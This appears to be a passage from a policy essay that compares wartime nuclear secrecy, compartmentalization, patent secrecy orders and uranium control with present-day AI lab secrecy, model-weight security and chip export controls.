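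The record on plutonium is similar. Turner held back his paper in May 1940, and by Ord's dates German scientists had the same idea in July and British scientists by early 1941. The Germans looked for plutonium but could not find any because they lacked a strong enough neutron source. The neptunium paper that had caused such alarm seems to have helped nobody at the time. Soviet scientists took notice of it only in 1943, after spies had told them about plutonium.

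### How the silence alerted Soviet physicists

Outsiders could see that the physicists had stopped publishing, even though they kept their results hidden. TIME reported in the early 1940s that atom-smashing research at the University of California was now secret, that American scientific journals had adopted "voluntary censorship", and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

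Ord says Soviet physicists realized in 1940 that the Americans must be working on a bomb, because well-known names were disappearing from the journals. The date is probably too early. Breit's committee only started work around June 1940, the month the neptunium paper appeared, so there were not yet many missing names to notice.

The historian David Holloway describes the well-documented case, from early 1942. Georgii Flerov, a young physicist serving in the Soviet air force, looked through American journals in a university library in Voronezh and found nothing new on fission and no response to a discovery of his own that the *Physical Review* had published in 1940. That April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to build a bomb. Ord himself says the Soviet programme expanded in 1942, which fits the later date. Spies were also sending reports to Moscow by then, so Flerov's letter was only one reason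 for the expansion.

### Patents as a means of control

A patent gives an inventor the sole right to use an invention for a number of years, in exchange for publishing how it works. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *This Week in Nuclear History*, shows how Vannevar Bush came to need patents even for a secret project. In March 1942 Bush was worried about two US patent applications for a nuclear reactor by Joliot-Curie and his colleague Hans von Halban. If the Patent Office granted them, the idea of a reactor would become public and foreigners would own it, but if the government challenged them, it would have to discuss atomic energy, possibly in court.

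A law from the First World War, which Congress had renewed in 1940, allowed the Commissioner of Patents to declare an application secret. Nobody would then examine, publish or dispute it until the secrecy ended. Bush had the French applications declared secret. An American court finally rejected them in 1959 because they were too vague to show how to build a reactor.

That summer Roosevelt ordered that patents be used to control as much of the project as possible. Manhattan District (1946), the volume on patents in the project's official history, reports that some early OSRD contracts had a "long-form" clause, which let the contractor keep its inventions and gave the government a free licence to use them for defence. Officials then renegotiated these contracts to a "short-form" clause, which let the government decide who owned each invention, and backdated the change to the start of each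 contract.

By the end of 1946, the project's patent lawyers had recorded 5,600 inventions in 493 classes and approved 2,100 for filing. Wellerstein's *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb* describes the aim as total legal ownership of the field, "from the raw ore as mined to the atomic bomb". The government filed its own applications under the same secrecy law. It filed one in September 1945 for a chemical test probably connected with uranium separation, and the patent was issued in July 2004.

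Ownership mattered because inventors could use it to bargain. Szilard tried to use his rights to the reactor to gain more say in how the project was run. Groves told him to sign them over or leave, and he signed. Seaborg's team was harder to deal with because it had done most of its basic work on plutonium before it had an OSRD contract. The inventors, the University of California and Bush all wanted the rights. The dispute lasted about ten years and ended when the government paid the inventors $100,000 each.

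The patents created a security risk. Groves's rules hid the work behind code names and divided it among people who each knew only a part. The patent applications explained it in plain language, and WVIA (2008) reports that they were all kept in a vault at the Patent Office. The patents were also useless against a foreign government that chose to ignore them. But they did stop anyone in the United States, including the inventors, from claiming ownership of any of the technology when the war ended.

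### Secrecy orders on private inventors

The same law applied to inventors who had nothing to do with the bomb. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) examines how it worked and what effects it had. Patent examiners referred any application that seemed relevant to defence to technical staff from four war agencies. The Patent Office issued a secrecy order if any one agency recommended it, but lifted an order only if all four agreed. Inventors could not appeal. From 1941, anyone who disclosed a secret invention risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

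The Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the war, covering roughly one in 25 applications. Their subjects included radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. The office cancelled nearly all of the orders on 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 were left by the end of the year, mostly on nuclear inventions.

Reviewers had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy, so Gross could not simply compare secret patents with others. He used two other comparisons, and left out the Manhattan Project's patents because they stayed secret after 1945.

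Gross first compared firms that had received at least one secrecy order, based on the share of their wartime applications that the government had made secret. Firms with a higher share were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was concentrated among small firms and those without OSRD contracts, which had no government customer for their inventions. Patent records cannot show whether these firms invented less or just stopped applying for patents, though Gross thinks at least some of them cut back on research.

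The second comparison relied on the mass cancellation. An invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one filed in 1945 was secret for only a few months. Among firms without OSRD contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited by later patents than secret ones from 1940, relative to other patents of the same type and year. The gap appeared mainly in citations from inventions filed three or four years later, and then faded. Secrecy seems to have reduced follow-up work for a few years, but not permanently.

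Gross also found evidence that the orders worked. He collected 1,143 new words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents and tracked their use in other patents and in Google's collection of scanned books. Until 1945, the words from secret patents were no more common than those from other patents. Once the orders ended, their use jumped. This shows that the inventions stayed out of print, but not whether spies got hold of them.

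### What AI companies withhold

The leading AI companies now withhold much of what researchers would once have published, mostly without being legally required to. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report omitted the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, largely to protect its lead over competitors. Companies also don't release many of their models and only let customers send requests to them. In April 2026 Anthropic went further and limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, to selected organizations under its Project Glasswing programme.

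This resembles 1940 in one important respect, which is that the people who made the discoveries are deciding what to withhold and can change their minds. Anyone who disagrees can publish, as Joliot-Curie did and as developers of open-weight models regularly do. But a system like Breit's would be much harder to organize for AI. Breit could reach nearly all of American physics through a few journal editors, whereas AI researchers can post a paper or a model online without asking anyone.

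AI companies also have different motives for secrecy than the physicists did. Physicists gave up credit and career prospects when they withheld a paper, which is why Szilard wanted to compensate the younger ones. The French team had a financial reason to publish. An AI company usually has a financial reason not to, so its secrecy is likely to last longer than a pact based on conscience. But that secrecy will not necessarily cover the most dangerous results. Breit's committee withheld papers for their military importance but let other researchers in the field read them. A company protecting its profits keeps a harmless but valuable method from its competitors, and may sell access to a risky model. Project Glasswing is closer to Breit's approach, since Anthropic restricted the model because of what it could do if misused.

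AI companies also advertise what their models can do, so a foreign government does not need to search the journals for gaps, as Flerov did.

Some people would like the state to go further and classify AI research. Mark and Scher discuss doing this on the model of the postwar law on nuclear secrets. Others doubt that more secrecy would help. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can badly damage deliberation inside organizations and the trust that cooperation needs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews their work along with 42 others that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

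The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is a peacetime version of the wartime patent law, and the government used it 1,171 times between 2005 and 2015. The government could apply the same power to AI inventions, but only if companies filed patent applications for them, and a company can avoid filing by keeping its training methods as trade secrets.

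## Dividing knowledge among the people who built the bomb

The Army could not build a bomb without giving parts of the secret to the people it hired. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) draws on a once-secret personnel report. Employment peaked at about 125,000 in June 1944, but contractors had hired about 610,000 people by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that around half a million people, or one American in 250, worked on the project before the war ended.

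The total was so much higher than the peak because workers kept leaving. Construction crews lost 20% of their workers in an average month at Hanford and 17% at Oak Ridge. Most of those who left had quit, citing illness, other jobs or poor conditions. As a result, people were constantly going home with whatever they had learned.

### Need to know

Groves relied on compartmentalization, giving each worker only the information needed for their own task. He called it "the very heart of security". According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, Bush's NDRC had copied the practice from the armed services in 1940, before Groves took command, but applied it mainly to research. The Army extended it to nearly every part of the project.

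The rules allowed people only the secret information they needed for their jobs. Supervisors organized employees into small teams that could not inspect or discuss each other's work. Engineers split up the blueprints of the plants so that no one could infer much from a single sheet. Suppliers had to make an item in one place and assemble it in another, and plant managers divided orders for raw materials among several firms. In code, Los Alamos was "Site Y", plutonium was "94", and Arthur Compton, who ran the research in Chicago, travelled as "A. H. Comas".

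Most of the workforce never knew what the project was for. The Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* recounts that when Bill Wilcox, a future Oak Ridge employee, asked at his job interview what he would be working on, he was told, "Secret! Secret, secret, secret!" Officials gave workers at the electromagnetic plant a plausible but false account of the process and its product. Security officers could not explain why silence mattered, so they appealed to patriotism.

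Investigators also checked people's backgrounds, but Groves put speed first and weighed each risk against what the person could contribute. In July 1943 he ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared, two weeks after an Army investigator reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party. Bush had made a similar judgment in February 1942, when the Navy refused to clear Compton because of petitions he had signed. According to Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, Bush replied that the press was already speculating about atomic energy, so it might be safer to bring physicists whose reliability was in doubt into the project, swear them to secrecy and watch them. Clearing people who already understood fission was a way to control what they did with that knowledge.

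Compartmentalization hid details better than it hid the project as a whole. In early 1945, seven Indian scientists on an official visit to the United States asked to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. Alarmed security officers searched for a leak, but the visitors said they had worked it out themselves, as any technical person could.

### The Navy's thermal diffusion columns

Philip Abelson, who co-wrote the 1940 neptunium paper, joined the Naval Research Laboratory in 1941. The Navy wanted nuclear submarines, and a reactor could be much smaller if it used slightly enriched uranium, which has a little more uranium-235 than the natural metal.

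Abelson's method, liquid thermal diffusion, needed only three 48-foot pipes, one inside another. Steam heated the inner pipe, water cooled the middle one, and a liquid uranium compound filled the quarter-millimetre gap between them. The temperature difference made the lighter molecules, which contained uranium-235, gradually collect at the top. One column could raise the share of uranium-235 from 0.7% to 1.4%. Abelson knew that reaching the 90% a bomb needed would take years.

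President Roosevelt had ordered that the bomb be an Army programme and that the Navy stay out of its deliberations. The project's leaders still knew about Abelson's work on thermal diffusion for the Navy. According to OSTI's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion*, Bush and Conant received reports on it in summer 1942, and a review in early 1943 recommended expanding it, though not as a replacement for gaseous diffusion. Groves also visited early on, but nothing came of the visit.

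These reviewers judged thermal diffusion as a way to enrich uranium fully, and it was too slow for that. They missed that it could cheaply do the first part of the enrichment and pass the result to another plant. Abelson saw the value of partly enriched uranium but had only patchy information about the Army's plants. In the Nuclear Museum's *Philip Abelson's Interview (1966)*, he said he had little communication with the gaseous diffusion team at Columbia "because of secrecy".

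Abelson heard, through what he called "a fairly good intelligence system of my own", that the team was in trouble, so he made sure a copy of his report reached Los Alamos. He gave a more colourful version in the Nuclear Museum's *Philip Abelson's Interview (2002)*, saying he was told to bring a summary to the balcony of the Warner Theatre at eight in the evening. William Parsons, a naval officer from Los Alamos, met him there. Edward Teller read the report and told Oppenheimer, who wrote to Groves in late April 1944.

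Groves, who was not up to date on the Navy's work, saw the point at once. He gave a contractor ninety days to get 2,142 columns running at Oak Ridge, using steam from the gaseous diffusion plant's power station. The slightly enriched uranium went into the electromagnetic plant, whose machines then produced more. Abelson recalled testimony to Congress that this shortened the war by seven days.

Compartmentalization was only partly to blame for the delay. Roosevelt had excluded the Navy, the Army and Navy were rivals, and Bush had the reports. The electromagnetic plant was also just starting production in 1944, so enriched feed would have been little use much earlier. But the project got the idea because Abelson worked around the limits on communication.

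### Uranium solution at Oak Ridge

Secrecy also created a danger inside the plants. Water slows neutrons, so enriched uranium dissolved in it can start a chain reaction with a small fraction of the amount a bomb needs. The radiation could kill anyone nearby, though the solution would not explode like a bomb. Someone who knew only that a bomb takes many kilograms of metal would see no reason to worry about a bottle of solution, and most people at Oak Ridge did not know even that.

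Going Postal's *Richard Phillips Feynman* retells how Richard Feynman, a young theorist at Los Alamos, went to Oak Ridge and found workers wheeling uranium solution around in glass containers. He had been instructed not to tell the employees about the danger. He replied, as he had learned to do before the trip, that Los Alamos could not be responsible for the plant's safety if the workers weren't told. The Army then let him explain the hazard.

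The story depends on Feynman's memory, and he was a practised storyteller. If it is accurate, Groves's rule should have allowed the explanation from the start, because the workers needed it to do their jobs safely. It was hard to decide who needed what, because the officers who controlled the information did not understand the hazard and the physicists who did were in New Mexico.

### Open discussion inside a fence

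Feynman had already seen what an outsider could contribute. *Los Alamos From Below* describes how his group at Princeton sent him to Chicago to learn about every team's problems. He suggested a different approach to one man, who half an hour later had solved a problem his team had worked on for three months.

The Army created Los Alamos because it considered universities too hard to control. No one could travel between the project's sites without Groves's permission, and censors read the mail. But Oppenheimer insisted on weekly scientific meetings, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. In a June 1943 memo, he sought a compromise between Groves's rules and the full exchange most scientists wanted. When Feynman arrived, the physicist Robert Serber was explaining to the theorists everything that Oppenheimer's group in California had worked out about the bomb. The scientists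 could talk to each other fairly freely because the Army had cut them off from almost everyone else.

They could not talk freely to the other sites. In the same month Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed that Los Alamos and Chicago could exchange only information that would help the work at both. The agreement named the people who could exchange it and put production reactors, weapons and timetables off limits. For the most sensitive questions, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago in person. Richard Tolman, Groves's own scientific adviser, worried that the rules might be too strict. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, complaining that the policy meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back".

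Openness inside Los Alamos also helped Soviet spies, who obtained their most useful information there. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that Groves's security force caught none of them there.

### Groves and Szilard on the delay

Groves thought that compartmentalization made the project faster as well as safer, by making people "stick to their knitting". Leo Szilard told a committee of Congress after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the project by eighteen months. He said people on the project had failed to realize that they could make enough uranium-235 for bombs, because the facts they needed to put together were held in different compartments.

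Neither Szilard nor Groves was neutral. Conant had warned Groves that Szilard wanted the scientists to run the project and would resent an Army officer in charge, and Groves was defending his own system.

Szilard's charge also fits the period before Groves took command better than the period after. By November 1941, ten months before Groves took over, the National Academy's reviewers had already estimated the cost of separating uranium-235 for a bomb. The failure to see that such a bomb was possible must have come earlier, when the NDRC's rules already divided the work and Lyman Briggs was keeping the British papers in his safe. Ord notes that the American programme went two years without considering a uranium-235 bomb that used fast neutrons, the only kind that works, until the British explained it. Szilard may well be right that secrecy caused a long delay, but eighteen months is a guess,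 and the delay was not caused by Groves's system.

The evidence from late 1942 onward is more mixed. Compartmentalization probably did little harm on the factory floor, where operators could run machines without knowing any nuclear physics. It did more harm in the laboratories. As early as December 1942, Compton asked for more people who were free of the restrictions. British officials who arrived late that year thought the existing divisions made efficient work impossible, and found that the Americans used them as an excuse to withhold information from an ally. James Franck, a German-born physicist in Chicago, said in September 1945 that the Army had been right to be unrelenting, but he called the wasted talent and time a "stiff price" for the country.

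### Congress and Truman

Groves applied the rule to the government as well. He wrote that no one could learn about the project "solely by virtue of his commission or official position", and that included members of Congress. Roosevelt had asked for "absolute secrecy" in March 1942, and officials took this to mean hiding the project's existence as well as its methods. Wellerstein explains that they had a reason to fear Congress more than Germany, because Germany probably could not stop the project if it found out, while Congress could cut the money or force a public debate.

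The leaders of both parties who approved the hidden appropriations in 1944 told almost none of their colleagues about the project. In February 1945 Albert Engel, a Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, demanded an explanation. He had heard that scientists had sold the President on "breaking down the atom", and that a barrel of the product would keep Berlin burning for a year. He threatened to oppose the budget and make the rumours public. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and another committee member talked him out of it by promising him a visit to some outlying sites.

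In May, Engel and four other members of the committee spent two days at Oak Ridge, where Groves showed them around. They returned satisfied that the money had been well spent, but the Army had already spent most of it. Senators did not see any of the plants until after Japan surrendered.

Stimson had turned away Harry Truman's questions about Hanford in 1943, and Truman became Vice President in January 1945. In an interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, Groves said that as far as he knew Truman learned of the project only when he became President, though he added that someone should check this. Roosevelt died on 12 April, less than four months before Hiroshima. Truman, who now had to decide how to use the bomb, had known less about it as Vice President than Soviet intelligence, which had been receiving reports from inside the project since early 1943.

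Supervision was also weak inside the executive branch. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 4*, Groves recalled not telling his superior about the trouble with the gaseous diffusion plant, and thought that no superior should have let him go "freewheeling". "If I had not produced, it would have been a terrible affair," he said.

There was a reasonable case for secrecy in wartime, since an elected President had approved the project and a few leaders of both parties knew about it. But so few people knew that hardly anyone could question the cost, the risks or the plans for using the weapon. The secrecy continued in peacetime, with less justification. In *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), on Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, the legal scholar Sudha Setty argues that officials also used secrecy to cover up failures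 that harmed people and the environment. For example, *How nuclear information has been hidden* (Harris, 2021) describes how American scientists in the late 1940s injected terminally ill patients with plutonium without their knowledge, and how the government's secrecy rules hid the experiments.

### Guarding model weights

Stolen bomb designs are of little use without fissile material, whereas stolen model weights are close to a finished product. The files can be several terabytes in size, but AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) notes that copying them would be trivial for anyone with unrestricted access. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks.)

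The leading companies have adopted some of Groves's methods. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI was limiting which employees could see new algorithms and products. Staff on one project had to check that a colleague had been admitted to it before discussing it in a shared office. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced that access to its model weights required approval from two people, and that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that stored them, which would give it time to notice a theft. Its security standard covered criminals and most other attackers, but not the most sophisticated state operations.

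Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have set out five levels of security for AI models. The first is meant to protect against amateur hackers, and the fifth against state agencies with a thousand or more specialists who can spend years on one target. While their hackers attack the network, these agencies can recruit insiders, tamper with hardware before delivery, and learn about a model from a data centre's power use and electromagnetic emissions. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights.

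Some people conclude from this that the state will have to take over. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made security part of his case for expecting a government AGI project. RAND's finding supports a weaker conclusion, because governments can vet staff, share intelligence about threats and set standards for secure buildings without owning the companies, as they already do with private defence contractors. They might demand something in return, such as early access to models (privileged access) or a say in who else gets them (gatekeeping). Ownership doesn't guarantee security either, since the US government owned the bomb programme and still lost its secrets to Soviet spies.

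Protecting weights should also be less disruptive than protecting physics was. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, told AI Frontiers that most work at an AI lab does not require direct access to a frontier model's full weights, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. Operators at Oak Ridge could similarly run machines without understanding the bomb. New training methods are harder to protect because researchers have to discuss them to improve them, and still remember them after changing jobs. Dividing that knowledge would probably slow research in the way Compton and Condon complained about.

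The weights are also hard to protect once a company sells customers access to the model, a problem Groves did not have with the bomb. Nevo said there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract sensitive information from it, including the weights.

Recruiting staff would also be a problem, because a remote, closed site like Los Alamos would have to compete with companies that offer high pay and ordinary lives. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that engineers ordered to rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Groves was recruiting during a world war, and Feynman put aside his thesis because he feared a German bomb.

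Background checks can take months or years, and by some measures nearly half of top AI researchers come from China. The Manhattan Project also relied on foreigners, including some from enemy countries, and Groves accepted the security risk when he needed someone. But many of his foreign scientists were refugees from the governments they were working against. A Chinese researcher today may have relatives at home whom Beijing could pressure, so vetters may be less willing to take the risk. Excluding all such researchers would deprive an American project of much of the top talent.

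Closed projects also make it harder for outsiders to check whether the work is safe. At Oak Ridge, the staff did not recognize a hazard until a visitor explained it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal way for technical staff on a government AGI project to raise safety concerns. A representative would argue the case so that the employee could remain anonymous, and leaders would have to resolve the complaint, not just record it. She also recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers and a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to block the training of new models. The board would need full access to the project, which Engel did not have. He sat on the committee that approved the bomb's budget but had to rely on rumours about a barrel that could burn Berlin.

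## Control of uranium and control of AI chips

By the end of the war, scientists in at least six countries had realized that an atomic bomb might be possible, but only the United States had enough fissile material to make one. According to Ord, an American uranium-235 bomb required about 10 tonnes of natural uranium, and the plutonium programme used about 500 tonnes to produce several bombs. A few mines could supply that much. Turning the uranium into fissile material was the hard part, and it required huge plants that absorbed most of the project's budget.

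*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a 1946 US government proposal for international control of atomic energy, explains why officials wanted to control uranium. Chain reactions are impossible without it. Thorium, which is slightly more abundant, can also yield fissile material, but only with a fairly large amount of uranium to start the process. A government that held all the world's uranium could therefore worry much less about who understood the physics.

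### The Combined Development Trust

Groves got about two thirds of the project's uranium from a Belgian company, Union Minière, which mined an exceptionally rich deposit at Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo. The company's director, Edgar Sengier, had shipped some of the ore to Staten Island in New York early in the war. The National Park Service recounts that in autumn 1942 Kenneth Nichols, Groves's second in command, heard of a request to send part of this stock to Canada. He quickly bought the stock, along with more ore still in Africa.

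Groves also wanted to keep uranium away from other countries, especially the Soviet Union, so he first had to find out where it was. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes a secret survey, the Murray Hill Area Project, whose staff went through tens of thousands of documents and compiled information on more than fifty countries. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust, which Groves chaired, to buy up uranium and thorium around the world. The Manhattan Project hid the money from Congress by transferring tens of millions of dollars to Groves's personal bank account.

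The most important deal was with Belgium. *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs to the American Ambassador* (1944) sets out the terms, which Paul-Henri Spaak, the foreign minister, sent to London in September 1944. Union Minière would deliver ore containing about 3.4 million pounds of uranium oxide, more than twice as much uranium as the wartime plutonium programme used. Britain and the United States would have first refusal on all Congolese uranium and thorium until the company fulfilled the contract and for ten years afterwards. In return, they would help the company get materials to reopen the mine, and would give Belgium a fair share in any commercial use of the ore for energy.

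The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, from December 1945, record Groves telling the committee, which supervised the Trust, that the policy was to seek "exclusive control of all deposits and supplies" wherever they were. He hoped to empty the Congo deposits within ten years. The Trust was trying to get complete control of Portugal's uranium, and British negotiators had already secured control over exports of thorium-bearing sand from the Indian state of Travancore. Groves also warned of a worldwide trend towards nationalizing uranium.

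According to Ord, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war. Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, gave a figure of 97%, but this was for current output from countries that already mined uranium. The Trust countries held only 35% of the large deposits of low-grade ore, which a government could use if it ignored the cost of extraction. The Soviet Union and Argentina held the rest. Groves also assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of only about 100 tons of uranium and thorium, so even a small supply escaping the monopoly would matter. He concluded that complete control of the world's resources was impossible.

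He still thought the Soviet Union would have trouble challenging the Trust's position, because its ore was so poor that it would have to ignore production costs. A group of project scientists in Chicago led by James Franck had already warned the Secretary of War against relying on a monopoly of raw materials, in *The Franck Report* (June 1945). The Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land, they wrote, and the chance that it had no large uranium reserves was "too small to serve as a basis for security".

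The scientists were right, and by 1948 the Soviet Union had enough uranium for industrial-scale production. Its government sent geologists across the country and invested heavily in mines, though most of its early ore came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The Trust may still have gained some time. The head of the Soviet programme thought that uranium captured in Germany had brought forward its first plutonium reactor by about a year, so ore was scarce enough to hold the programme back. By the late 1950s, according to The Conversation's *How a rich uranium mine thrust the Congo into the centre*, prospectors had found uranium in many other countries and engineers had learned to use lower-grade ore. The United States no longer depended on the Congo.

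### The Nth Country Experiment

If the ore could not be a permanent barrier, it mattered how hard a bomb was to design. In spring 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California set out to test how hard it was. Four countries had the bomb by then, and American officials worried about an unknown number of others getting it, a concern they called the "Nth country problem". The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified records, has reconstructed what the laboratory did.

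Livermore chose two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and asked them to design a bomb that would give a small country some influence in foreign affairs. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. They could use published literature and the laboratory's computers, but no secret information. They communicated with their supervisors only in writing, so that nobody could help them by looking surprised at a wrong answer. They chose the harder of the two wartime designs, partly because it was a more interesting problem, and finished it by the end of 1966.

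Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the final report, told the team that their bomb would have made an explosion "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, concluded that there was no evidence the design was a success. Government censors had removed almost everything that would show whether it worked. In the surviving fragments of Livermore's own review, the reviewers' calculations differed from two of the designers' numbers, and the reviewers thought the team was too confident about the size of the explosion.

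Records released since then weaken his conclusion a little. Frank told officials in briefings after the experiment that it had succeeded, and a State Department official who attended one called the design "workable". But Frank was speaking for the laboratory that ran the experiment, and nobody ever built or tested the bomb.

At the least, the experiment makes it likely that a few capable physicists could make substantial progress on a bomb design using public sources. It doesn't show that any three physicists could have done the same, and Frank doubted this because Livermore selected its researchers strictly. Unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, the team also knew from the start that a bomb was possible and had twenty years of published research to draw on.

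Designing a bomb was only a small part of getting one. Livermore's report estimated that the plants to produce plutonium would cost about $60 million, and that running them would take several hundred people and $10 million a year. It concluded that plutonium would be the largest expense of the programme.

### Skills that are hard to write down

A design on paper also leaves out much of what people need to know to build it. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing something and cannot fully put into words. A person who has read everything about riding a bicycle will still fall off at first. They reasoned that if weapons designers stopped working and trained no successors, their skills would be lost, and a later generation would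 have to partly reinvent the bomb.

In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article of the same year, they set out some of their evidence. Some of the physicists who started the Manhattan Project thought designing the weapon would be easy once they had the fissile material. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the work would be too simple. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them solving engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, later gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, but Soviet scientists needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original.

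The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks, because Soviet engineers also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. The four years therefore do not show how much of the delay came from missing skills. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives a better example. When Livermore opened in 1952, its designers had access to American fissile material and everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two test bombs failed, and one did not destroy the tower it stood on. This example is also imperfect, because the new laboratory was trying out unfamiliar designs.

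Dennis thinks that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme, but will probably make it slower, more expensive and more prone to early failures. That seems a fair reading of the record. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves did not rule out that someone willing to take short cuts could build a crude bomb fairly quickly. Their argument also does not really conflict with the Nth Country Experiment, which ended before anyone had to make the parts.

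The skills a technology demands can also change over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but later they could buy a machine. Similarly, training a frontier model still takes experienced people, but a customer can use the finished model without their skills.

### Who makes AI chips and who owns them

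People who want to control AI the way governments control nuclear weapons usually focus on chips, because training a frontier model requires very large numbers of them. Hatz describes several proposals that treat chips as the counterpart of fissile material. One of them, "Chips for Peace", would have a group of states regulate frontier AI at home and share its benefits widely, while restricting chip supplies to countries that refuse to take part. Critics object that such a group would deepen inequality between countries, which is also a common complaint about the nuclear regime.

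The supply chain for these chips is about as narrow as the one for uranium in 1945. Nvidia, Google and Amazon are American companies that design their own chips, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can make. The US government therefore needs other countries' cooperation to control chips, much as Groves needed Belgium's to control ore.

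Once made, the chips go mainly to American companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, which researchers use as a standard unit. Google owned around a quarter of this total and Meta about a tenth. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from larger companies.

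Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their dataset and China had 15%. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's total, and the Chinese figures are especially uncertain, but missing data can't easily explain such a large American lead. The American share is not far from the Trust's share of high-grade ore, but the Trust was buying for two governments, while private companies own most of the computing power.

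### Export rules since 2022

The US government doesn't own these chips, but it controls who abroad can buy them. It has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have extended licensing to most of the world. The Trump administration dropped it in May, two days before companies had to start complying.

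Policy on chip sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 the administration required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. By August it had agreed to grant licences in exchange for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. The Commerce Department changed its rules the following month to allow such sales case by case. Groves, by contrast, had spent money to keep uranium away from a rival.

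Rules on sales also left a gap that could not have existed for uranium. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one in another country. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this remote access. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule puts more scrutiny on sales to foreign data centres that rent out their machines. The rule also requires licences for five more countries, which *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), lists as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil.

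### Smuggling and Chinese substitutes

Some chips reach China illegally. On 8 December 2026 the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment against three men over servers containing Nvidia chips. According to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026), prosecutors allege that a Chinese electronics executive diverted the servers to China while working for the company Megaspeed. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) adds that some of the customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military. The group allegedly showed American inspectors replicas because the real servers were already in China. No court has yet decided whether the charges are true.

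The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If each chip was about as powerful as an H100, 140,000 would be roughly 2% of the world's stock at the end of that year. A single large training run can use fewer chips than that, so that many is enough to matter to a Chinese developer, but it would not bring China close to the American total.

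China is also making its own chips. The technology company Huawei designs AI chips that Chinese factories produce without ASML's most advanced machines, which the Dutch government bars ASML from selling to China. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. One American supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, already had that many in March. Bloomberg gave a higher estimate in September, reporting that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output.

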